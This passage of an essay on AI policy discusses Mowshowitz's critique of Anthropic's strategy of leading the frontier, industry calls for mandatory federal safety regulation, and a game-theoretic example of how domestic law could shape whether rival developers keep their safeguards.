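Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying in front so that others copy its good practices. He argues that rivals copy the practices but also respond to the speed. Because he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate, he doesn't think copying them makes up for the effect of the speed. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place. In the developers' game, Anthropic's conduct would then send two public signals, with its safeguards encouraging restraint and its lead encouraging racing. The net effect would depend on which signal each rival expected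 the others to follow.

The companies now say voluntary measures are not enough. Lehane called on Congress to pass mandatory requirements, with independent verification, for the few companies that build the most capable systems. Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and slow development when safety falls behind. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees. Both think companies should remain liable for harm they cause, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety.

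The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, although the group's own longer-term plan puts international coordination first. In the example where one careless developer spoils restraint for everyone, five developers keep their safeguards only if θ is above 0.8. If American law required four of them to keep their safeguards, the fifth, abroad, would no longer have to guess what the others would do. It would do best to keep its safeguards at any positive θ, provided it believed the law was being enforced, which American evaluators could help to show. If its own θ were negative, it would race anyway, while the law still restrained the other four.
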